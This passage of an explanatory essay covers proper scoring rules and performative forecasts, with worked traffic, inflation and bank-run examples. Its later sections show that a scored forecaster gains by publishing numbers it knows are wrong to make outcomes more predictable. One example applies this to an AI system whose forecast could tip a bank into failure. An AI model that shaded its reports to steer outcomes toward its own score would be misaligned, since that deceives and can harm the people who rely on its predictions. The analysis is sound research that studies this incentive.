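# Proper scoring rules and honest reporting when predictions affect outcomes

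## What do proper scoring rules guarantee, and what do they assume?

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster based on the probabilities she reported and the outcome that occurred. The rule is proper if reporting what she believes gives her the highest expected score. Meteorologists were the first to grade forecasts this way, and economists later used the same formulas to elicit people's beliefs. Public forecasting tournaments now use them to rank entrants. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory and its uses.

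Proper scoring rules guarantee honest reporting only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. A weather report doesn't affect whether it rains, but a traffic report affects traffic, and a gloomy economic outlook affects what investors do. A fairly small literature, mostly from 2010 onwards, covers what forecasters paid under a proper scoring rule will report when their forecasts affect the outcome, and whether another payment scheme would work better.

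### Paying a weatherman

In 1956, the computer scientist John McCarthy posed the problem using the example of a weatherman. As McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, a client pays the weatherman by comparing his probabilities with the actual weather, and the first task is to find a payment that leads him to report his real probabilities. Economists call the client the principal, meaning the person or institution that asks for the forecast and sets the payment.

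Suppose the weatherman believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. An obvious scheme pays him whatever probability he gave to the outcome that occurs. If he says 80%, he gets 0.80 if it rains and 0.20 if it stays dry. This scheme rewards him for exaggerating. If he reports a probability p of rain, he expects 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 100%. Reporting his true belief earns him 0.58 on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.70. In *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes on experimental economics, Healy concludes that under this "linear" rule, anyone whose belief is above one half should report 100%, and anyone whose belief is below one half should report zero.

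Some notation makes the requirement precise. Write S(p, 1) for the payment when the forecaster reported p and the event happened, and S(p, 0) for the payment when it did not. If she believes the true probability is q, her expected score is

S(p, q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every belief q and every report p. It is strictly proper if S(q, q) is strictly larger whenever p differs from q, so that the honest report is the only best one. For example, suppose a rule gives a score of 1 if the forecaster put more than half her probability on the outcome that occurred, ½ if she reported exactly 50%, and 0 otherwise. This rule is proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% cannot gain by lying. But she would get the same score by reporting 51% or 99%, so her report reveals very little about what she believes.

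### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the first rule of the right kind in 1950. The Brier or quadratic rule charges the forecaster the squared distance between her report and what happened, counting the event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not:

S(p, 1) = −(1 − p)², S(p, 0) = −p².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a fully confident wrong one scores −1. If the weatherman believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so, his expected score is −(0.7 × 0.09) − (0.3 × 0.49) = −0.21. If he says 80%, it falls to −(0.7 × 0.04) − (0.3 × 0.64) = −0.22, because exaggerating helps him a little on rainy days and hurts him more on dry ones. For any belief q and report p, the expected score is −q + 2pq − p², and its slope with respect to p is 2(q − p). The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest at p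 = q.

The logarithmic rule, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

S(p, 1) = ln p, S(p, 0) = ln(1 − p).

Under the logarithmic rule, the weatherman's expected score is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or about −0.611, if he honestly reports 70%. If he reports 80%, it is 0.7 ln 0.8 + 0.3 ln 0.2, or about −0.639, so exaggerating again lowers his expected score. The table compares both rules with the linear one for a forecaster who believes the chance is 70%.

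| Report | Expected score, linear rule | Expected score, Brier rule | Expected score, log rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.54 | −0.220 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.210 | −0.611 |
| 80% | 0.62 | −0.220 | −0.639 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.300 | minus infinity |

As the last entry in the log column shows, a forecaster who declares something certain and turns out wrong gets an infinitely bad score. This is the log rule's best-known feature, and it means the rule can't be rescaled to fit a bounded payment scale. Both rules are in everyday use. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the tournament site Good Judgment Open scores its forecasters by the Brier rule and that Metaculus uses the log rule. The log rule is also used in machine learning. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the cross-entropy loss on which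 developers train large language models is the log score with its sign reversed.

Many recent papers treat scores as penalties, so that lower is better, whereas here higher is better. With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier rule adds up the squared gaps over all of them. Applying that version to rain counts the same error twice, once for "rain" and once for "dry". Neither difference changes the forecaster's best report. It also stays the same if the principal multiplies a proper rule by a positive number or adds a bonus that depends only on the outcome.

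### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

The two rules share a structure. McCarthy stated the general result in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Hendrickson and Buehler's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971) extended McCarthy's version using convex analysis. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005, published in a journal in 2007) gave a simpler and more general proof, and most later papers cite it.

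The theorem concerns the honest payoff, G(q): what a forecaster expects to earn when her belief is q and she reports it. A scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function G (a curve that bends upwards, like a bowl) such that

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that it has no straight stretches.

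This can be seen on a graph with the forecaster's belief q on the horizontal axis and her expected score on the vertical axis. For a fixed report p, her expected score is the average of the scores for the two outcomes, weighted by q and 1 − q, so its graph is a straight line. Each possible report gives one such line, and a forecaster with belief q picks the line that is highest at q. The curve of best attainable scores is therefore the upper edge of a family of straight lines, which is always convex. Properness requires the line for report p to reach this curve at q = p. Since no line rises above the curve, the line for p is tangent to it there.

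Any convex curve can also be turned into a proper scoring rule. The payments S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are the heights, at q = 1 and q = 0, of the curve's tangent at p. For the Brier rule the curve is G(q) = −q(1 − q), with slope 2q − 1. At a report of 80% the curve has height −0.16 and slope 0.6. The tangent there has height −0.16 + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04 at q = 1, which is the Brier payment when it rains, and −0.16 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.64 at q = 0, the payment when it stays dry. At q = 0.7 the tangent has height −0.22 and the curve has height −0.21. The difference, 0.01, is the expected loss to a weatherman who believes the chance of rain is 70% but reports 80%.

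That gap has a name, the divergence. Writing it d(p, q), the theorem splits any expected score in two:

S(p, q) = G(q) − d(p, q).

The first term is the expected loss from an honest report, and the second, the divergence, is the loss added when the report p differs from q. The divergence is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only when p = q. For the Brier rule it is (p − q)², so a ten-point exaggeration raised the weatherman's expected loss by 0.01. For the log rule it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

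A loss of 0.01 is small on a scale from −1 to 0, so the guarantee is weaker than it first sounds. Honest reporting gives the best expected score, but a forecaster with a slight reason to shade her report loses little by doing so. For small errors, the expected loss is roughly half the curvature of G times the square of the error. That curvature is 2 everywhere for the Brier rule. For the log rule it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which equals 4 at even odds and about 101 at 99%, so the log rule penalizes small errors about near-certain events much more heavily than the Brier rule does.

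A principal's budget limits how sharply G can curve. If payments must stay between 0 and 1, every tangent line to G has a slope between −1 and 1, so the total curvature from 0 to 1 is at most 2. The quadratic rule spreads this total evenly, so any rule that curves more sharply than the quadratic rule in one place must curve less in another. Healy states as a theorem that the quadratic rule therefore has the largest minimum curvature of any rule on this scale.

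### Easy questions pay better

For the log rule, the curve is G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). This curve and the Brier curve are both lowest at q = 1/2 and rise towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

| True probability | Honest payoff, Brier rule | Honest payoff, log rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.250 | −0.693 |
| 70% | −0.210 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.090 | −0.325 |
| 99% | −0.010 | −0.056 |

A perfectly honest and perfectly informed forecaster scores far better on whether the sun will shine in the Sahara than on a coin toss. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the Sahara's sunshine is easier to predict. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing average scores from different sets of forecasts, since some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others.

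One might try to correct for the difficulty of the question by measuring each forecaster against a benchmark. Atmospheric scientists do this with "skill scores", which divide the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical average, by the improvement an ideal forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier version, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, so the damage may be slight over a long record. Still, this suggests that it is hard to remove the effect of question difficulty from the payment while keeping the rule proper.

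An honest forecaster's expected payoff is not lowest at even odds under every proper rule. Healy discusses a strictly proper rule that pays half the sum of one and the Brier score, plus another half point if the event occurs. An honest forecaster who gives the event probability q expects to earn ½(1 + q²). This is 0.5 when the event is impossible and 1 when it is certain, so she would always prefer that the event be more likely.

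None of this does any harm as long as the forecaster cannot affect the probability of the event. In the split S(p, q) = G(q) − d(p, q), her report p appears only in the divergence d(p, q). She may wish the principal had asked her about the Sahara, but her report cannot change G(q), so she can only improve her score by making the divergence as small as possible, which she does by reporting truthfully.

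### What the guarantee takes for granted

The argument assumes, among other things, that the forecaster cares about her average payment and is indifferent to risk. Healy shows why this matters with a choice among three offers: $100 if the event happens, $100 if it does not, or $75 either way. A risk-neutral person takes the sure $75 when her belief lies between 25% and 75%. A cautious person takes it over a wider range of beliefs, so taking it no longer reveals which side of 75% her belief is on. Savage suggested either keeping the stakes small or paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The second remedy replaces the assumption about risk with one about how people combine probabilities. Healy describes the experimental evidence for that assumption as poor in general, though better where the experiments used scoring rules.

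Proper scoring rules also assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. Boutilier (2012) studied experts who have a stake in what the principal does with the forecast, and found that they usually have a reason to misreport to sway the decision. Boutilier designs a payment that offsets this incentive.

The most important assumption here is needed even if the forecaster is risk-neutral and cares only about her score. It is the fourth on McCarthy's 1956 list, that neither the forecaster nor the principal "can influence the predicted event", as quoted by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They add that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, usually without mentioning it.

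McCarthy's weatherman satisfies this assumption. The client in the 1956 paper acts on the forecast, and the payoff depends on both the action and the weather, but an action such as cancelling a picnic doesn't affect whether it rains. The guarantee holds however people respond to a forecast, as long as their response doesn't affect the outcome used to score it.

The mathematical result depends on two assumptions. First, the forecaster must have no private means of changing the event. A weatherman who believed in a 70% chance of rain and could seed the clouds would raise his expected Brier score from −0.21 to 0 by making rain certain and forecasting 100%. Decision theorists call the bettor's version of this problem moral hazard. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) analyses a gambler who can shift the odds of the events she bets on. Second, the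 report itself must not affect the event, even through people who are strangers to both the forecaster and the principal. If publishing 80% instead of 70% changes what people do, and that changes the event, then q is no longer a fixed number that the forecaster is trying to match.

A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it forecasts. Researchers on scoring rules took the term from machine learning. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of heavy traffic, which may lead drivers to change their routes. Oesterheld and colleagues model such cases with a response function f, where f(p) is the probability the forecaster assigns to the event once she has published p. They assume that the forecaster knows f and that the principal does not. The forecaster may still be unsure of other things, such as whether it will snow or how many people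 will read the forecast. f(p) is then her average probability for the event over those possibilities.

Suppose a radio station announces the probability p of a jam on the main bridge each morning, and the probability of a jam after drivers hear the announcement is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. If the station announces 0%, everybody takes the bridge and a jam is 90% likely. If it announces 80%, enough drivers take the tunnel instead to lower the probability to 50%. Only an announcement of 60% is still correct after drivers respond to it. A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, so if the chance of rain is 70%, f(p) = 0.7 for every p.

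The forecaster's expected score is now S(p, f(p)), and the earlier split becomes

S(p, f(p)) = G(f(p)) − d(p, f(p)).

Under the Brier rule, the station's forecaster expects a score of −0.25 − 0.09 = −0.34 from announcing 80%. The −0.09 is the penalty for being wrong by thirty percentage points. The −0.25 is the expected score for an honest report at even odds, the lowest an honest report can get, and her announcement is what made the odds even. The weatherman's report could not change this term, but hers does, so the rule no longer guarantees honesty.

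## What counts as an honest forecast when publishing it changes the odds?

An honest weather forecaster reports the probability he believes. For the radio station's forecaster, that rule is circular, because what she believes about the bridge depends on what she announces. Her belief matches her announcement only at 60%. That makes 60% a fixed point of the response function f, meaning a forecast p for which f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, and Boeken and colleagues call them correct forecasts.

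This standard is useful because a listener can plan her morning around the forecast when the gap between p and f(p) is zero or small. If nothing limits the gap, she can conclude nothing about the bridge from hearing "80%".

Researchers also call fixed points self-fulfilling forecasts, though the name suits only some of them. When the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% is a fixed point, but publishing it does not make it correct.

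### When a correct forecast exists

A correct forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the probability jump. At p = 0 the resulting probability f(p) cannot be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be higher. The curve of f therefore starts on or above the diagonal where f(p) = p and ends on or below it, and an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere. For events with more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

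Economists used this argument long before anyone applied it to scoring rules. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that if someone can predict an event correctly in private, a correct public prediction is also possible in principle, as long as people's reactions are known and continuous. They were answering the worry that social scientists can never make correct public predictions because people react to a prediction and so make it wrong. Herbert Simon applied the same reasoning to election polls in the same year. Voters may move toward the candidate a poll shows ahead, or toward the one it shows behind. But if the vote changes smoothly with the published figure, there is some figure that will match the vote when published. To find it, a pollster has to know how voters respond, and there may be more than one such figure.

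There is exactly one correct forecast if the probability of the event responds weakly enough to the forecast. Let the sensitivity L be the most that f can change per unit change in the forecast (the Lipschitz constant). For the bridge, L is 0.5, since each extra point in the announcement lowers the chance of a jam by half a point. If L is below 1, two different forecasts p and r cannot both be correct. If they were, f(p) would equal p and f(r) would equal r, so f(p) and f(r) would be as far apart as p and r. But when L is below 1, f(p) and f(r) must be closer together than p and r.

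If the sensitivity is below 1, the station can also find the correct forecast by trial and error. Suppose it announces 80% and observes over many mornings that jams occur 50% of the time. It then announces 50% and observes 65%. If it keeps announcing the frequency it last observed, its forecasts run 80%, 50%, 65%, 57.5%, 61.25%, each half as far from the correct 60% as the one before.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If f is continuous and falls as the forecast rises, it crosses the diagonal only once, however steeply it falls. But if the slope is steeper than −1, the station's trial and error would overshoot by more each time and never settle.

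If f jumps, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which policy makers impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%. Distancing is certain to prevent the infections, and without it they are certain to occur. A forecast of 90% therefore makes the probability 0%, a forecast of 20% makes it 100%, and no other forecast is correct either. A forecast that makes itself wrong is a self-defeating prophecy, and the case where every forecast does so is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma. The station's forecast of 80% also defeated itself, but a forecast of 60% would have been correct.

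Real governments are less mechanical than this. Suppose the chance that they act rises linearly from 0% at a forecast of 45% to 100% at a forecast of 55%. Between those values, the probability of the infections is f(p) = 5.5 − 10p. A forecast of 50% is then correct, because the authorities act half the time, so in theory the dilemma disappears. But the sensitivity is now 10, meaning that each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the probability by ten points, and a forecaster who publishes 51% brings it down to 40%. She could use the correct forecast only if she knew almost exactly how the authorities would react.

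Covid-19 forecasters have also avoided the problem by forecasting only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite 2021 work by Johannes Bracher and co-authors, who chose horizons so short that changes in public health measures would have little time to affect the numbers.

### A bank with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with the opposite trouble. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast of p is

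f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product vanishes at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts are correct.

| Published forecast of a run | Probability of a run after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The sensitivity here peaks at about 1.25, just enough to allow more than one fixed point. The middle one is unstable. If the newspaper updated its forecast each day to the probability that the previous day's forecast had produced, a forecast starting at 59% would drift down towards 10%, and one starting at 61% would drift up towards 90%.

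In this example, requiring accuracy puts almost no limit on what the forecaster can bring about. Any forecast the newspaper prints will be within 8.1 percentage points of the resulting probability, and within 5.4 points if the forecast is between 10% and 90%, so its record would look fairly accurate in every case. Yet the number it chooses determines whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail. Three forecasts satisfy f(p) = p, so that condition alone doesn't determine which one to publish. How a scoring rule would score each of them is a separate question.

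Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that a very capable forecasting system would ideally not consider how to influence the world at all or, failing that, would choose good fixed points over bad ones. They suggest that if a system does report fixed points, people could try to use it only on questions with a single, desirable fixed point.

### Other things an honest forecaster might report

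*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) defines the honest report differently, as the probability that held before publication, and counts any other report as manipulation. How much this differs from the fixed-point standard depends on how people respond to the forecast, and Chan models two kinds of response.

In the "drift" model, the probability moves towards the forecaster's report. The new probability is α times the report plus (1 − α) times the original probability, where α measures the forecast's influence. Inflation may work this way, because people who expect prices to rise buy early, which pushes prices up. If the original probability was 90% and the forecaster reports 90%, the new probability is also 90%, so the same report is honest by both standards.

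In the "reversion" model, a confident forecast pulls the probability back towards 50%. In Chan's example, a candidate's supporters stay at home because they have read a forecast that victory is nearly certain. If the forecaster reports p, the new probability is 0.5w plus (1 − w) times the original, where w = 4(p − 0.5)². If the candidate's original chance was 90% and the forecaster reports 90%, then w = 0.64 and the chance falls to 0.32 + 0.324 = 64.4%. The 90% report is honest in Chan's sense, but it is more than 25 points too high once voters have read it. The forecaster would have to report about 78% to be right after publication.

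The better number depends on what the reader will use it for. A historian who wants to know how strong the candidate was before the forecast came out needs the 90%. Someone deciding whether to bet on the candidate the next day needs odds that include the forecast's effect, and would lose money by trusting the 90%.

Chan acknowledges that what counts as manipulation is unsettled. If every possible forecast changes the probability, the forecaster strictly cannot avoid manipulation, and the question becomes which manipulation serves the user best. The phrase "before publication" is also imprecise. A forecaster who already knows that she will publish 90%, and knows how voters respond, puts the probability at 64.4% even before she publishes. The original probability leaves out the effect of her own forecast, so it may not match her full belief at any time.

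One can ask explicitly for the probability the event would have if nobody read the forecast. In Chan's models this equals the original probability, because only the forecast changes the odds. In other settings the two may differ. For example, depositors used to a daily forecast might take a missing one as a sign of trouble, so withholding it could also change the odds.

Suppose that a jam on the bridge is 70% likely on mornings when the station says nothing. A forecaster working to this standard announces 70%, and the chance of a jam falls to 55%. A road planner can learn from her forecast how likely a jam is when no forecast is published. The standard also gives her no reason to think about how drivers will react, which is close to the ideal that Oesterheld and colleagues describe. But a driver who takes 70% as the chance of a jam this morning is off by fifteen percentage points, and nobody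 can check the forecast against that morning's traffic, because drivers have already reacted to it.

Another option is a conditional forecast, which predicts the result of each action that might be taken. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster would say that many infections are certain without distancing and certain not to happen with it. Both statements are true whatever the policy makers decide, so the prophet's dilemma is gone. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it projects temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution. Boeken and colleagues show that, if one knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed exactly when the forecast has no remaining connection with the outcome once the action is fixed. If the Covid-19 forecast also frightened people into staying at home, whatever the government did, the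 forecast for "no distancing" could again make itself wrong.

A conditional forecast is the most useful kind for someone choosing between the actions, but it is of little use to someone who has no say in the decision and wants to know what will happen, because it leaves out how likely each action is. Only the part about the action taken can be checked against what happens.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

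Philosophers have a parallel debate about private beliefs, which can also change the odds of the events they concern. It arose within accuracy-first epistemology, the view that beliefs are good to the extent that they are close to the truth, and that the rules of rational belief hold because following them promotes accuracy. Its defenders measure closeness with proper scoring rules, often the Brier rule. They had also adopted a version of McCarthy's assumption, considering only cases in which the probability of an event does not depend on how strongly a person believes it will happen.

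In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves dropped that assumption in "Epistemic Decision Theory", published in the journal *Mind*. In one of her cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. In another, Alice's insecure boss prefers employees who lack confidence, so if she believes to degree x that she will get a promotion, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. In the notation used here, Bob's response function is f(x) = x, so every degree of belief is a fixed point. Alice's is f(x) = 1 − x, and its only fixed point is 50%.

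Bob and Alice could choose their beliefs the way decision theorists tell people to choose actions. Evidential decision theory ranks an option by how well things can be expected to go given that one takes it, and causal decision theory ranks it by what taking it would bring about. Here the confidence itself changes the chances, so the two theories agree. With confidence x, Bob's expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero at 0% and 100%, so under both theories he should be certain, one way or the other. Alice's expected squared error is (1 − x)³ + x³, which is lowest at 50%, where her belief matches her chances.

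Greaves had conflicting intuitions about Bob. Bob's belief matches his chances at any level of confidence, but certainty also makes it match what happens. According to Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Greaves accepted that only the extreme beliefs are rational.

Greaves found another case harder to accept. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she believes to degree x that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x. If she believes what she sees, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her total expected squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that the child is not there, her error about that child is 1, but all ten others are certain to come out and she predicts this exactly, so her total is 1. With fewer than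 four children in the summerhouse, she would do better to believe her eyes. Greaves regarded the trade as an "epistemic bribe" and thought that Emily should take it under every plausible accuracy-first theory, although it is plainly irrational to deny what is in front of one.

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that Greaves conflates two kinds of evaluation. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs, like the detective's record, are good to the extent that they fit the world, while actions are good to the extent that they change the world in the way one wants. So adopting a false belief about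 the child may be the best thing Emily can *do* if she cares only about accuracy, but she would know that the belief itself was a bad one.

On this view Bob may hold any degree of belief, since each one matches his chance once he holds it. If Alice were 80% confident, she would know that her chance was 20% and would have to rate a belief of 20% as more accurate than her own. But if she moved to 20%, her chance would become 80%. She can be content only with a belief of 50%. In all these cases, the beliefs Konek and Levinstein approve are the fixed points, meaning the beliefs that match the chances once they are held.

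Carr agrees that Greaves is wrong about cases like Bob's, but thinks the defence has a drawback. In Carr's example, a yoga teacher who is always right tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. Suppose you previously thought that, if this were true, your chance would be 50%. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, you should now be 50% confident. Accuracy-first philosophers had claimed that following this rule always maximises expected accuracy, but here it does so only if the calculation ignores the effect of your belief on the handstand. If you count that effect, as decision theorists do for any other choice, expected accuracy is highest when your confidence is 0% or 100%.

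An accuracy-first philosopher who counts the effects of a belief can still say that belief aims at accuracy, but has to give up conditionalization. Ignoring those effects preserves conditionalization, but then the quantity being maximised is no longer how accurate you can expect to be, and it becomes unclear why anyone should care about it. Carr would ignore the effects, but says that the rules for doing so still need a justification. Konek and Levinstein try to justify them with their comparison to the detective. Whether they succeed depends on whether someone who wants accurate beliefs has a good reason to turn down an easy way of getting them.

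Others have drawn more radical conclusions. Carr reports that Michael Caie, also in 2013, used cases of this kind to argue that it can be rational to hold degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) argue that epistemic decision theory confuses two projects, and that Propriety, their name for a norm most of its practitioners accept, cannot be true within it.

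Bob's case closely resembles a published forecast, except that a forecaster can publish a number she doesn't believe. Publishing is an action, which even Konek and Levinstein would judge by its effects. Their reply explains why her belief should match f(p), but gives her no reason to make the report p match it too. When a forecaster paid by the Brier rule chooses which number to publish, she is in the same position as Emily deciding whether to take the bribe.

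### Correct forecasts that do harm

Even a forecaster who always reports a fixed point, a forecast that proves correct once people act on it, can leave people worse off. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues made this argument in 2025 about models that predict how patients will fare. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of dying if doctors treat him and a 90% chance if they do not. If a model forecasts 90%, the doctors judge treatment futile and withhold it, and the forecast is correct. If the model forecasts 40%, they treat him, and that forecast is correct too. A hospital that checked only whether forecasts matched death rates would find no fault with either, although 50 more of every 100 such patients would survive under the 40% forecast.

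In the reverse case, a Covid-19 forecast leads a government to prevent the predicted infections, so the forecast turns out badly wrong but does a great deal of good.

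## Why does a proper score reward a report the forecaster does not believe?

The radio station's forecaster knows that 60% is the only announcement that will still be right after drivers have heard it. Her expected Brier score for announcing it is −0.24. If she announces 57.5% instead, a few more drivers take the bridge, the chance of a jam rises to 61.25%, and her expected score rises to −0.23875. She therefore does slightly better by publishing a number she knows to be wrong.

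The split of the expected score into an honest payoff and a divergence explains where the gain comes from. For the Brier rule it reads

S(p, f(p)) = −(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term is the loss from being wrong, and the second is the loss from unpredictability, which is largest at even odds. Announcing 57.5% adds a loss of 0.0014 for being wrong but lowers the unpredictability loss from 0.24 to 0.2373. Boeken and colleagues call the second term the entropy and say a forecaster who lowers it this way is manipulating towards easier problems.

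### A little error for a lot of predictability

The bridge is a mild case, because a forecast of jams makes jams less likely. The incentive is stronger when a forecast pushes the event towards itself, as in Chan's "drift" model. Suppose an economist forecasts whether inflation will exceed 4% next year. The chance was 60% before she said anything, and each percentage point she adds to her forecast adds α points to the chance:

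f(p) = 0.6 + α(p − 0.6).

As long as α is below 1, the only correct forecast is 60%.

Suppose α is 0.4 and she announces 61%. The chance becomes 60.4%, so her report is off by 0.6 percentage points, which adds 0.000036 to her expected penalty. But the event is now slightly easier to predict, which lowers the expected penalty by about 0.0008, more than twenty times as much. The increase is much smaller because it is the square of the error, while the reduction is roughly proportional to the change in the chance. So a small enough move away from the honest report, in one direction or the other, nearly always lowers her expected penalty.

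Later steps pay less, because the squared error catches up. If x is the distance of her report from 60%, her expected score is

−0.24 + 0.2αx − (1 − 2α)x²,

which is highest at x = 0.1α/(1 − 2α), provided that α is below ½ and the resulting report is no more than 100%. The table gives the best report for several strengths of influence. Reporting 60% would earn −0.24 in every row.

| Influence α | Best report | Resulting probability | Loss from being wrong | Loss from unpredictability | Expected score |
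|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | −0.2400 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.0007 | 0.2386 | −0.2393 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.25% | 0.0028 | 0.2350 | −0.2378 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | −0.2320 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | −0.2000 |

The best report first reaches 100% when α is 4/9, or about 0.44. At that point the economist reports that high inflation is certain, although she believes its chance is 78%.

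### The condition for the best report

The same calculation works for any proper scoring rule whose curve G is smooth. Start from the general form of a proper rule and replace the fixed belief q by f(p):

S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p).

Here g is the slope of G. To find the best report, differentiate with respect to p. The product rule gives g(p) + g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1). The two bare copies of g(p) cancel, which leaves

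g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

At a best report strictly between 0 and 1 this must be zero, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

Oesterheld and colleagues derive the condition in this form, along with a version for any number of outcomes. Under this condition, the gap between the forecaster's report and her belief equals her influence on the event times her stake in it, divided by the strictness of the rule. Her influence, f′(p), is how much the chance of the event changes when she changes her report slightly. Her stake is the slope g(p), which equals S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the difference between her score if the event happens and her score if it doesn't. The strictness is the curvature g′(p), which determines how fast the penalty for a wrong report grows.

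For the Brier rule, g(p) = 2p − 1 and g′(p) = 2, so the condition becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

The economist with α = 0.4 satisfies this condition at 80%, where the gap and the right-hand side, 0.4 × 0.3, both equal 0.12. For the log rule, the condition is p − f(p) = f′(p) · p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)). Under that rule, the same economist would report about 73%, which would make the chance of high inflation 65%. She would never report 100% unless that report made high inflation certain, because she would otherwise risk an infinite loss.

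The condition can hold at the worst report as well as at the best. When α is 0.6, the economist satisfies it by reporting 30%, which produces a chance of 42% and her lowest possible expected score. The condition can also fail at the best report when that report is 0% or 100%. In the last row of the table, the gap is 0.20 and the right-hand side is 0.25, so she would report more than 100% if she could.

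### The forecaster as a trader

To see why the economist has a stake in the event, suppose the principal produces the same Brier scores with a fine and a set of contracts. The principal fines her one point if inflation exceeds 4%, and sells her contracts that each pay one point if it does. The price starts at zero and rises linearly as she buys, reaching p when she has bought 2p contracts. Reporting p amounts to buying until the price is p, by which point she has spent p² in total. If inflation exceeds 4%, she collects 2p and pays the fine, which leaves her with 2p − 1 − p², or −(1 − p)². If it doesn't, she loses the p² she spent.

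An economist who believes there is a 60% chance of high inflation, and cannot change that chance, stops buying contracts when the price reaches 60%. Each contract up to that price costs less than she expects it to pay, and any further contract would cost more. If inflation is high, her 1.2 contracts pay 1.2 points and she is fined one point, so she ends up 0.2 points better off than if it is low. This does not affect what she does, because she cannot make high inflation more likely.

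If she has influence, with α = 0.4, buying another fraction of a contract at slightly above its value loses her almost nothing and raises the value of everything she already holds. So she keeps buying until the price reaches 80%. At that price, raising her report by another percentage point means buying 0.02 contracts, each costing 0.80 and worth 0.68, for a loss of 0.0024. It also raises the chance of high inflation by 0.4 points. Her net stake has grown to 0.6, so that increase is worth 0.004 × 0.6 = 0.0024. The gain only offsets the loss, so she stops buying.

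Under this arrangement, the principal still learns the price at which the economist stops buying, but that price no longer equals the economist's belief. A stock trader who buys to push up the price of shares he already owns is in a similar position.

When a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecaster's stake depends on payment details that otherwise wouldn't matter. A bonus that depends only on the outcome gives the forecaster another reason to bring that outcome about. One rule in Healy's lecture notes pays half of one plus the Brier score, and another half point if the event occurs. Its slope is g(p) = p, so the forecaster always has a stake in the event happening. With α = 0.2, the economist's best report is 63.3% under the plain Brier rule and 80% under this one, although reporting 80% makes the event only 64% likely.

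### When the forecast works against itself

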